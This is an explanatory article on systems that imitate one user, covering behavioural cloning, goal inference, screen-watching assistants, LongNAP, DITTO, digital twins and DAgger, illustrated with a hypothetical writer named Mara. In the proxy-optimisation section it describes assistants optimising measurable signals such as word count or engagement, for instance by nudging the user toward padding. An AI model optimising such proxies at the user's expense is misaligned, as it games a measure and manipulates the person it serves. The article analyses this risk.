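# Learning to imitate one user: habits, goals and the risk of optimising a proxy

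## What does it mean for a machine to learn from one person's behaviour?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from examples of someone else's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries actions itself and learns from the results. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, illustrates imitation learning with a self-driving car. While a person drives, the car records its camera and sensor data along with each turn of the wheel, and a model learns to predict the driver's action from that data. Developers also use imitation to teach large language models to follow instructions, by training them on examples that people have written.

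Most systems that learn from human behaviour learn from many people, but some learn from a single user and then act on that person's behalf. For example, an assistant might watch someone work for a month and then take over part of the work. This is appealing because showing is often easier than explaining, and many preferences are hard to put into words. But people also do many things they would rather not do, and a recording of their behaviour includes those too. A system that learns from the recording may copy the user's mistakes or strengthen the user's habits, and a system that aims at something measurable may end up pursuing the measurement instead of what the user wanted.

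### Mara's mornings

Suppose a user named Mara wants to finish a book. She snoozes her alarm on 80% of mornings, and on 60% of mornings she opens her messages before she writes. She spends six of her eight working hours on messages and two on writing.

Mara's behaviour, her goals and what a system can measure are different things, and most of the trouble comes from confusing them. The figures record her behaviour. She wants to write the book, and because she stands by that aim when she thinks it over, it counts as an endorsed goal. Snoozing is a habit, an action she tends to repeat in a situation whether or not it serves her goals. Habits and goals can be hard to separate. Some of the six hours go to her editor, whom she needs for the book, and an extra ten minutes in bed may help her write better. A system can't tell from the figures alone which hours were useful.

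A system can measure only what is accessible from where it runs. Software on Mara's laptop can log clicks, typing and switches between windows, and it can count words. It cannot log why she opened her messages, and a word count does not measure whether her chapter is any good. These limits matter even for a system that only copies. CeSIA describes a failure called confident incorrectness. People who demonstrate a conversation for a language model seldom ask questions whose answers are common sense to them. The model learns to ask equally few questions but lacks the background knowledge that made them unnecessary, so it makes things up in the same assured tone it uses for everything else. Similarly, Mara might confirm a meeting without checking her calendar because she settled the date by phone the night before. The log contains only the invitation and her confirmation, so a system that copies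 it learns to confirm meetings without checking.

### Three designs

A designer who has Mara's data can build a system that copies her actions, one that infers her goals and pursues them, or one that maximises a signal such as clicks or approval.

Copying is the simplest. It produces a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Mara's own behaviour amounts to a policy: at her desk in the morning, messages first with probability 0.6, the book first with probability 0.4. The training data are demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of her behaviour. The basic method is behavioural cloning: cut the demonstrations into pairs of situation and action, then fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. The aim, in CeSIA's account, is to match the demonstrator as closely as possible, "regardless of what the demonstrator's goals might be". In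 symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise the log-likelihood

L(θ) = Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what Mara did in it, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to her doing it. Higher is better, and a score of zero would mean predicting every action with certainty.

Suppose the record covers 100 mornings, 60 with messages first and 40 with the book first, and the policy has a single parameter p, the probability of messages first. Then L(p) = 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p). L is largest when 60/p = 40/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6 and a score of about −67.3. A policy with the proportions reversed, p = 0.4, scores about −75.4. Mara might wish she always started with the book, but a policy that always does so gives probability zero to what happened on 60 of the mornings, so it scores minus infinity, the lowest possible score.

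Goal inference uses the same recordings to work out what the person is trying to achieve. A reward function is a numerical score of outcomes that a designer builds a system to maximise. Mara's might give ten points for a finished chapter and take one away for each day her editor waits for a reply. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain what the person did, and the system can then pursue that reward by its own methods. CeSIA gives the example of a backflip, which humans, dogs and Boston Dynamics robots each perform differently. A machine that has worked out what counts as a backflip need not copy anyone's movements. Likewise, a system that had worked out that Mara wants to write a book might hold back her messages until noon, which she has never done herself. The inference needs an error model, which is an assumption about how a person's actions depart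 from what would best serve her goals. The usual algorithms assume no departure at all, so Mara's six hours of messages would count as evidence that she prefers messages to the book.

Signal maximisation trains the system to raise a number the designer can measure, such as minutes of use, thumbs-up ratings or words typed per day, without first working out what Mara wants. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the user wants. Proxies are often quite good when nothing is optimising them. Ordinarily, the more words Mara types, the more of her book she has written. But a system rewarded for word count can raise it by nudging her towards padding and away from revision, because every bad paragraph she cuts lowers the total. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target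 once someone optimises it hard.

### Where the optimising comes in

A pure copier gets its score from the match between its predictions and a finished record. Nothing it could do to Mara would change that record, and the log-likelihood has no term for her clicks, her mood or her book. If the copier opens her messages on 60% of mornings, it does so because she did, and training has given it no reason to bring about more messages than that. (It may still reproduce plans of hers. If Mara is angling for a longer deadline, a good copy of Mara will angle too.)

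CeSIA lists a related defect of behavioural cloning. If a model finds a better pattern in the data than the one its demonstrator followed, it will discard it, because the training objective favours performance at the human's level and no higher. This is a loss for a user who hoped for some improvement, but it is also a reason to expect that a model that only imitates will not push any single metric to an extreme.

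Proxy optimisation therefore comes from identifiable steps that developers add. A team may take a model that copies the user and train it further, with reinforcement learning, on users' ratings. It may leave the model unchanged but have it draft twenty replies and send the one that a scoring program ranks highest, which is optimisation at the time of use. Or it may test two versions of a product on the public and keep the one that people open more often. The company has then selected for engagement, even though engagement appears nowhere in the code. Goal inference carries the same risk, because a reward function that is slightly wrong is itself a proxy, and the system then optimises it.

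### Why one user is different

Mara provides one morning of data a day. After 100 mornings, the 95% margin of error on her 60% is about ten percentage points either way. After twenty, roughly a working month, it is more than twenty points, which is too wide to tell whether she usually opens messages first. Some situations, such as the week before a deadline, come up only once or twice a year. Developers can work around the shortage by starting with a model trained on many people and adapting it to one person. Where the system lacks data on Mara, it then relies on what people in general do.

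When a model learns from thousands of people, one person's odd slip has little effect, though a slip that most people share will survive the averaging. When it learns only from Mara, nothing averages out her quirks, and the data look the same whether she leaves subject lines blank because she prefers to or because she is in a hurry. Keeping her quirks is partly the point, since the average of an early riser and a night owl describes neither of them.

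The result is also harder to check with only one user. A company with a million users can give a new feature to half of them and compare the two groups, but there is no second Mara without the assistant to compare her with. She could switch it off in randomly chosen weeks, although what she gets used to in one week may carry over into the next. Otherwise, she is the only judge of whether the assistant serves her, even though it influences her all day.

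According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), its coding agent, Codex, began in October to suggest the user's next message based on the conversation so far. Users can press Tab to accept a suggestion, but must still send the message themselves. A developer could score these suggestions by how well they match what the user would have typed, which measures imitation, or by how often the user presses Tab, which measures approval. Users might often accept a bland suggestion because it saves effort, even if it differs from what they would have written. Once a suggestion is on the screen, nobody can observe what the user would have typed without it. A record of sent messages will also mix sentences the user wrote with sentences the user only accepted.

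### Products that learn by watching

Two products from the summer of 2026 learn from a user's screen in different ways. One is a recording feature in Claude Cowork, the part of Anthropic's desktop app that carries out tasks; Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported its launch on 21 July. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes the procedure. The user starts a recording and does the task as usual, for up to about ten minutes. Claude receives a video of the screen, the clicks, the typing and anything the user says aloud, and uses them to draft a "skill", a set of written instructions that it can consult later. The user reads the draft and saves or dismisses it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes a change to that skill instead.

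OpenAI had released a similar tool for Codex on 18 June, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Record and Replay*. Both companies ask the user to supply what the recording leaves out. Anthropic advises people to talk while they work, because the screen does not show why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. In *Record & Replay*, OpenAI tells users to state their goal before they start and to add any "hidden preferences" afterwards, such as naming conventions and decision points. Mara also chooses what to demonstrate, and people don't choose to demonstrate snoozing.

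With the second product, Computer History, the user does not have to choose that moment. OpenAI launched it for the Mac on 13 August, announcing that it lets ChatGPT "learn from everything you do on your computer" (reproduced in Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*). OpenAI's guide, *Using your computer and browser*, describes narrower access. The feature is off until the user turns it on, the user picks which apps and websites to include, and ChatGPT can draw only on the activity the feature captured. An earlier version, Chronicle, took screenshots. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* explains that the new one logs clicks, typing, shortcuts and switches between apps, and that OpenAI's servers turn these into plain-text memories that stay on the user's machine until the user deletes them.

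The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* found a new summary every ten minutes, one of them almost 700 words long. It covered work on an article, a brief exchange of messages with a colleague and a visit to ChatGPT's settings, labelled in the summary as "likely related" to the article. That guess about the visit's purpose is probably correct. The summary included no such guess for the messages, so a reader could not tell whether they were part of the work or a break from it. Mara's log would have six hours of such entries a day.

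As their makers describe them, both products produce text that an existing general model reads later, rather than fitting a new model to the user. A skill is in effect a policy in prose (in this situation, take these steps). Mara can read and correct it, which she could not do with a list of parameters. Because the general model already exists, whatever the maker has trained into it, by imitation or by optimising for people's ratings, is there before Mara records anything.

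9to5Mac reported that Computer History may also suggest turning a repeated workflow into a skill or an automation. Repetition is a sensible sign that automating something would save time, but habits also show up in a log as repetition. The workflow that recurs most on Mara's laptop is dealing with messages, and if ChatGPT offered to make it quicker to start, Mara would have to decide whether she wanted that.

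## How well can a model reproduce one person?

The screen-watching products of 2026 write notes about a user for a general model to read. Researchers have gone further by training a separate model for each person and measuring how closely it imitates them. The results depend heavily on whether the model must predict what the person does next, write the way they write, or answer questions as they would.

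### The next two minutes on a phone

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) presents LongNAP, a model that predicts a phone user's next eight actions from the previous 16 and a memory of older ones. Each action is a short description, such as "opens messages", and covers about 15 seconds on average, so the forecast spans about two minutes. In the paper's example, a user snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02, and the model predicts another snooze.

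The team took its data from Screenomics, an archive of screenshots from adults' phones, and picked 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in spring 2021. This gave 1.9 million screenshots and 1,837 hours of screen time. There were too many screenshots to label by hand, so the team built a pipeline called NAPsack. It drops screenshots in which little has changed and passes the rest in batches to a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), which describes each action in a few words. The pipeline produced 359,219 actions without any effort from the users.

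Some of those descriptions are wrong. The team tested NAPsack on three sessions at one author's computer, for which two authors had written 354 descriptions. A language model judge rated how well NAPsack's descriptions matched theirs at 0.70 out of 1 when NAPsack had clicks and keystrokes as well as screenshots, and at 0.60 with screenshots alone. The phone archive contained only screenshots.

To make a prediction, LongNAP first writes a brief note on what the user seems to be doing. It uses this note to search its memory, which holds its earlier notes and the actions they were about. It then writes a longer note that uses the search results, and predicts eight actions from it. In an example from the LongNAP paper, a researcher has just read the reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes that the user may revise the paper. Its search retrieves older notes describing a user who procrastinates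 heavily on writing, prefers Slack and delegates to co-authors. It then predicts that the user will scroll through some experiment results and message the co-authors about the remaining work.

In training, the model makes four attempts at each prediction. The judge compares each attempt with what the user did next and scores its similarity from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning makes the better attempts, and the notes that led to them, more probable. The best note is saved to the memory. This is still imitation, even though it uses reinforcement learning, because the reward depends only on how closely an attempt matches what the user had already done. Each user got a separate model, trained on the first two weeks of data and tested on the fourth week.

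LongNAP averaged 0.38. Supervised finetuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to a language model, reached 0.21 with the same base model and data. The best system without any training on the user, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with relevant past actions in its prompt, scored 0.27. So two weeks of one person's phone use were not enough for plain cloning to beat this stronger general model. Among five users, LongNAP's average fell to 0.30 without the notes and to 0.32 without the memory.

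A score of 0.5 means roughly that the predicted and actual sequences share the same main actions but differ in details or order. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5. Among the tenth of cases where the model was most confident, judged by how closely 20 of its predictions agreed with one another, 26% did. That is respectable for a task with thousands of possible answers, but an assistant that acted on even these predictions would be substantially wrong about three times in four. Newer models would probably do better. The base model was small, and the team ran out of budget while some scores were still rising.

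LongNAP's scores on individual users ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and much of the spread reflects how repetitive their days are. One person used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 on that user, compared with 0.42 for prompted Gemini. Another user looked at houses by day and switched between social media apps at night. Training on that individual raised the score from 0.24 to 0.39.

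### Predicting procrastination

If LongNAP predicts at nine o'clock that Mara will open her messages, answer two and read the news, and she does, it gets full marks. It would get the same marks for correctly predicting that she would open her manuscript and write, because the score depends on whether the prediction is correct, not on whether she is working or procrastinating.

As with behavioural cloning, shifting the predictions towards the book would only lower the score. This becomes a problem when something acts on the predictions. Shaikh and colleagues released a simple assistant called SleepWalk, which passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that carries them out on a computer. They note that a habitual procrastinator "may not want to use a model that helps them procrastinate". In their example of the paper reviews, the note about procrastination helped the model to predict what came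 next, but the reward does not train the model to learn whether the user minds procrastinating.

*Act2Intention* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether a model can infer a user's intentions rather than predict their actions. It pairs 72,511 intentions with over 700,000 phone actions across 52 apps. An intention is closer to a goal than a tap on the screen is. But Mara also intends to check her messages when she checks them, so a model could infer all her intentions correctly without any indication of which ones she endorses.

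### Writing like one person

An assistant that drafts Mara's emails has to write the way she does, but she is unlikely to write hundreds of samples for it. DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, works with fewer than ten. The method starts with a short round of ordinary finetuning on her emails. The model then writes its own drafts for the same tasks, and training treats Mara's email as better than every draft, so nobody has to compare them. Seven emails with ten drafts each give 70 comparisons. As the model changes, it writes new drafts, which training mostly treats as worse than Mara's emails but better than older drafts.

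For a task x, let y⁺ be Mara's email and y⁻ a draft. Training reduces the loss

−log σ( α log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − α log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from after the first finetuning, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of Mara's email and halves that of the draft. With α = 1, the quantity in the outer brackets is then log 4, σ turns it into 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Ordinary finetuning only raises the probability of Mara's text. DITTO also lowers the probability of what the model would have written by default, such as hoping that a message finds the reader well.

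The researchers tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, training it on seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average. It won 72% on the emails and blog posts, where finetuning alone won 57%, and 83% on the news articles, where finetuning alone won 74%. GPT-4 with the author's texts in its prompt came closer to DITTO on the emails and blog posts, where DITTO's lead over it was not statistically significant.

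Sixteen people then supplied four emails each and chose between drafts for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and finetuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 46.9% when it followed instructions written by the participants, although many participants were doctoral students with experience of prompting. This supports the idea that, at least for style, giving examples is easier than writing instructions.

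The participants chose the draft they preferred, which was not necessarily the one most like their usual writing. They had also written their demonstrations for the study, often by editing a GPT-4 draft, so they had some reason to take care. DITTO's derivation assumes that the demonstrator's text is the best available by the demonstrator's own standards. If Mara supplied emails she had written in a hurry between meetings, with blank subject lines, training would rank them above a complete and courteous draft.

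A model can also imitate a person's style convincingly without making the decisions they would make. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chat clone of their lead author from ten years of messages (434,085 in total), a personality test and a short autobiography. Friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous partners about problems such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and tried to pick out the real author. They chose the clone over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the clone in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. In 30 rounds with human impostors among groups of friends, people picked the right person 17 times, which is also close to chance. If friends can't reliably tell each other apart in this test, passing it doesn't show that a clone would make the author's decisions.

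### Answering like one person

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, usually because its prompt contains that person's earlier answers. Most recent tests use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and background.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and put the same questions to their twins. To measure accuracy, they divided the gap between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The measure is generous, because even random answers score 0.629.

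Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gathered richer material from 1,052 Americans, who each filled in surveys and spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to held-out questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), describes a test in which models read interviews with 54 people and predicted their views on health care, surveillance and housing under hypothetical conditions the interviews had not covered.

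| Test | Accuracy without information about the person | Accuracy with it | Same person, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 19 new studies | 73.4% | 74.8% | Asked only once |
| Park and colleagues, General Social Survey | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| HugAgent, new situations, with GPT-4o | 39.8% | 63.1% | 85.7% |

The tests define accuracy differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In the first row, a model that knew nothing about the person achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over random answers. Adding 14 demographic facts raised accuracy to 74.6%, and adding the remaining hundreds of answers made no significant difference. In the second row, the figure without personal information comes from giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that figure and the rate at which people matched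 their own answers two weeks later. HugAgent's interviews also helped a great deal, but longer ones did not reliably help more. One model's accuracy in new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interview went on.

Twins also make systematic errors. Peng and colleagues found that they varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, showed more factual knowledge and more careful reasoning, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. A twin of Mara built from questionnaires might therefore be more sensible than she is and underestimate the hours she spends on messages, whereas the screen activity given to LongNAP would have included those hours.

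### Knowledge of people and knowledge of a person

A twin can score well by knowing how people usually answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated this from knowledge of the individual by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to this question + noise.

Suppose people rate the statement "I answer messages the same day" at 70 out of 100 on average, and Mara gives it 90. Perhaps 5 of the extra 20 points come from her tendency to rate everything highly, 12 from her feelings about messages, and 3 from her mood that day. A system that predicted 70 for everybody would miss her rating by only 20 points, even though it used no information about her.

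The people in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, a few weeks apart, so the researchers could estimate the sources of variation around the average answers. Noise accounted for 38.8% of it, people's general tendencies for 6.4%, and their particular responses to particular questions for 54.8%. The digital twins captured about a tenth of this last part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of it, so a good deal of it is predictable in principle.

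In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is slightly unfair to the twins, since there is no average for a question that nobody has answered yet. It still undermines the common practice of reporting accuracy as a percentage of people's agreement with themselves. An earlier evaluation scored the twins at close to 90% on this measure, which sounds like a near-perfect copy, but in a reconstruction of that evaluation the language model scored 89.0% and the average answer 92.6%.

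The personal records contain more information than the twins extract from them. A standard regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the variation around the averages, against 5.3% for the language model, though the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question. Finetuning a model on many participants' answers reduced how much of people's particular responses it recovered.

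How a person's records are organised has a small effect on accuracy. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences and priorities. This raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points compared with using the raw transcript, mainly on questions about prices. Most of the gain came from the section on preferences and priorities. The section on ways of making decisions made no significant difference overall.

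These findings conflict less than they seem to with the strong results of Park and colleagues. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and a person's opinion on one such topic is often a good predictor of their opinion on another. Ahn and colleagues saw the same pattern. The twins' recovery of people's particular responses accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4 on 29 other questions. Twins seem to predict a person's answers best on subjects close to those the person has already discussed.

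Choices are harder to predict than opinions. Park and colleagues also had their participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of these choices. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Whether Mara writes in the morning is also a choice, so a twin that predicts her politics correctly may still predict her writing poorly.

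Other recent work also finds that a model's accuracy about groups is weak evidence of its accuracy about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models' predictions of personality scores often stayed close to a population average, so a low average error did not show that a model had learned anything about the person. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated players reproduced how much groups cooperate but not the variety of individual strategies. Models can also be wrong about groups. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center study, found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that synthetic respondents tend to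 exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. An assistant that lacks data on Mara and relies on patterns from people in general may therefore exaggerate the traits of people like her.

The same split applies to LongNAP. Two weeks of training on Mara's phone would teach a model both what Mara does and what phone use looks like in general, and the score of 0.38 reflects both. The team also trained a single model on ten users and tested it on five new ones, with a separate memory for each. It averaged about 0.26, which was 13% better than prompted Gemini, though it only matched Gemini on two of the five. Models trained on those five people had averaged about 0.38. Gemini also scored slightly lower in the test on new users, so that test was probably a little harder. Allowing for this, training on the particular person seems to have added about 0.1 to the score.

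A cleaner check would be to use Mara's model to predict a stranger's morning. Ahn and colleagues did the equivalent with survey twins, matching each twin's predictions with a different participant. The share of variation explained fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04%, so the twins had captured some real information about individuals, but not much.

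## Why does a copy fail in situations the person never showed it?

When Shaikh and colleagues tested LongNAP, every prediction started from 16 actions the user had really taken. An assistant that acts for Mara has to continue from its own actions, including its mistakes, which can lead to situations her recordings don't contain. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use.

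Suppose Mara always answers her editor on the same day. Her assistant mistakes one of the editor's emails for a newsletter and archives it. Two days later the editor writes again, annoyed. Mara's log has no examples of an annoyed editor, because she always replied promptly. The assistant has nothing relevant to copy, so it is more likely to get the second email wrong too. This is called compounding error, because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

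### How small errors add up

Suppose Mara's morning has 100 steps, and the assistant goes wrong on 1% of steps as long as it is in situations she has been in. If it recovers from each error at once, it makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step on average. If it never recovers, step t is fine only when every step up to and including t went well, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of bad steps is then

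(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

Longer tasks make this worse. If the copy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and never recovers, a morning of 100 steps has 4.9 bad steps on average and a morning of 200 steps has 18.8, nearly four times as many. If it recovers immediately, the average only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general rule. Let T be the number of steps, also called the horizon, and let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations that the person gets into. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the total. Behavioural cloning then guarantees only that

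J(copy) ≤ J(person) + T²ε.

For Mara's 100 steps, the bound allows up to 100 extra bad steps, so it is looser than the calculation above, but in some tasks the number of extra bad steps does grow with the square of the task's length. The bound compares the copy with Mara as she actually behaves, including the hours she wastes.

Ross and colleagues also showed the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human player steered around a track that floats in space, and a simple model learned to steer from the recordings. The model kept falling off, and more recordings didn't help, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of getting back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The copy often got stuck right against an obstacle because the demonstrations never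 included a jump from that position.

Language models can also become less accurate because of their own earlier mistakes, even when the task stays the same. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers, then showed them one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total of the number listed for each word. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted into the chat history, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. An assistant built on a current reasoning model may therefore avoid it, but it would still have no example of how Mara handles an annoyed editor.

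### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect data in the situations the copy reaches. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as a loop:

1. Record the person and train a first copy on the recordings.
2. Let the copy act, and save every situation it gets into. In early rounds the person may take some of the turns, so that the copy doesn't spend the whole round stuck in one place.
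3. Ask the person what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the copy that does best on a validation test.

On the floating track, with one lap of training per round, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off after 15 rounds.

DAgger's guarantee has roughly the form

J(copy) ≤ J(person) + uTε,

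plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that come up while the copy is learning to act, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. If the person can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². But if one action can spoil everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. Mara's assistant faces both cases. She can find an archived email and apologise in five minutes, but she can't recall an unfinished chapter that the assistant has sent to a reviewer.

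To use DAgger, Mara would let the assistant work on a copy of her inbox and then go through what it did. For the annoyed email, she would write the apology she would have sent, and the next version would be trained on it. But labelling a hundred situations would take about as long as doing the work herself. With ThriftyDAgger, a later method described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), she would be asked only about situations that seem unfamiliar or risky. A situation counts as unfamiliar if several separately trained copies respond to it differently, and as risky if the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. Both estimates can be wrong, in which case she would be asked at the wrong moments.

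Mara's answers are also hypothetical. If she is asked in the evening what she would do at nine o'clock with an empty page and 12 unread messages, she might say she would write. DAgger would record that answer as her behaviour, although on 60% of mornings she does something else.

The method works for language models too. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model in the role of the person. The larger model can label thousands of situations, a task that would bore Mara. After plain imitation of the larger model's work, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 22.9% of 466 test problems and an 8-billion-parameter one solved 23.4%. With DAgger, they solved 27.3% and 29.8%. The smaller gain could be partly luck with this number of problems, but a comparison of the 4-billion-parameter student with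 its teacher, in situations the student itself had reached, also favours DAgger. Under plain imitation the two first grew more alike and then drifted apart as training went on, whereas under DAgger they stayed close.

### When recordings are enough

For years, theorists took the difference between T² and T as the main reason to prefer DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do much better than the old bound suggests. They studied cloning with the log-likelihood, the usual training objective, and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that the copy loses compared with the demonstrator is at most

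8R · log(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs, R is the largest total reward a run can bring, and N is the number of policies that training could choose from. The horizon does not appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.

The proof uses the probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, rather than at each step, because the loss from a departure is at most R however many mistakes follow. When the same parameters govern every step, a longer recording contains more evidence about them, so the chance of a departure need not rise with the length of the run. The arithmetic about Mara's morning still holds for a copy with a fixed error rate of 1% and no recovery, which makes 37 bad steps, but longer recordings may lower that error rate.

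The bound describes how the loss grows but gives little information about its size with one person's data. With 1,000 candidate policies, 100 recorded mornings and δ = 0.05, it guarantees only that the copy loses at most 85% of R. A neural network has far more than 1,000 candidate policies, which makes the bound even looser.

Mara also fails to meet the conditions. She does not do the same thing every morning, and Foster and colleagues proved that when a demonstrator varies, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon. Asking the person does not remove this penalty in general. The model must also be able to represent the person's policy exactly. The experiments met this condition by design, because each demonstrator was a neural network and its copy had the same architecture. Length made little difference to how well the copies did with a simulated walker or an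 Atari game. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex policy and the copies did worse. No one knows what architecture would represent Mara exactly, and when the model can only approximate the demonstrator, the horizon penalty can return.

Mara's help may be most valuable when the copy is too simple to represent everything she does. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner does not need to represent the demonstrator's whole policy if it can question the demonstrator about the situations it reaches by acting. It only needs to represent how much reward each action would lead to if the demonstrator took over afterwards. For example, Mara may read her newsletters in an order that depends on a dozen trivial things. Copying the order exactly takes a complicated model, but a much simpler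 one could represent the fact that the order makes no difference. They also proved that, in general, this simpler model is not enough when the learner has only recordings. In simulated control tasks, their method beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

The problem is worse for actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. A copy can choose exactly the app Mara would have chosen, but it can only approximate her steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some tasks a smooth, deterministic copy's error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. Here T is the number of steps, and over 100 steps 1.05ᵀ is about 131. This can happen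 even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance.

A copy can fail in new situations because the same recordings can fit two different systems in which the demonstrator would make opposite corrections. The demonstrator knows how to stay on course and never strays in the direction that would distinguish the two systems. When a small error pushes the copy in that direction, a smooth rule that matches the recordings can steady at most one of them. Doing nothing would steady both, but would not imitate the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a task, the copy's score on held-out recordings improved during training while its behaviour in use got worse, and random actions eventually did better than any of the trained policies.

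Robotics researchers already use techniques that help, such as committing to several actions at a time and using diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Recordings with more natural variation also help, because they show the demonstrator making corrections. Most of what Mara's assistant does is discrete, such as opening or sending something, so these results matter more for a car that learns her driving.

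### When more information makes a copy worse

Giving an assistant everything on Mara's screen can make it worse at imitating her. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why, using an example of two models that learn to drive from recordings. The first model sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. In the recordings the light is on during nearly all braking, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recordings well, but on the road the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second model can't see the light and has to learn to brake for pedestrians, so it drives better.

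The first model treats an effect of the action as its cause, an error called causal confusion. More recordings of the same kind don't remove the error, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. An intervention would separate the two, such as switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes.

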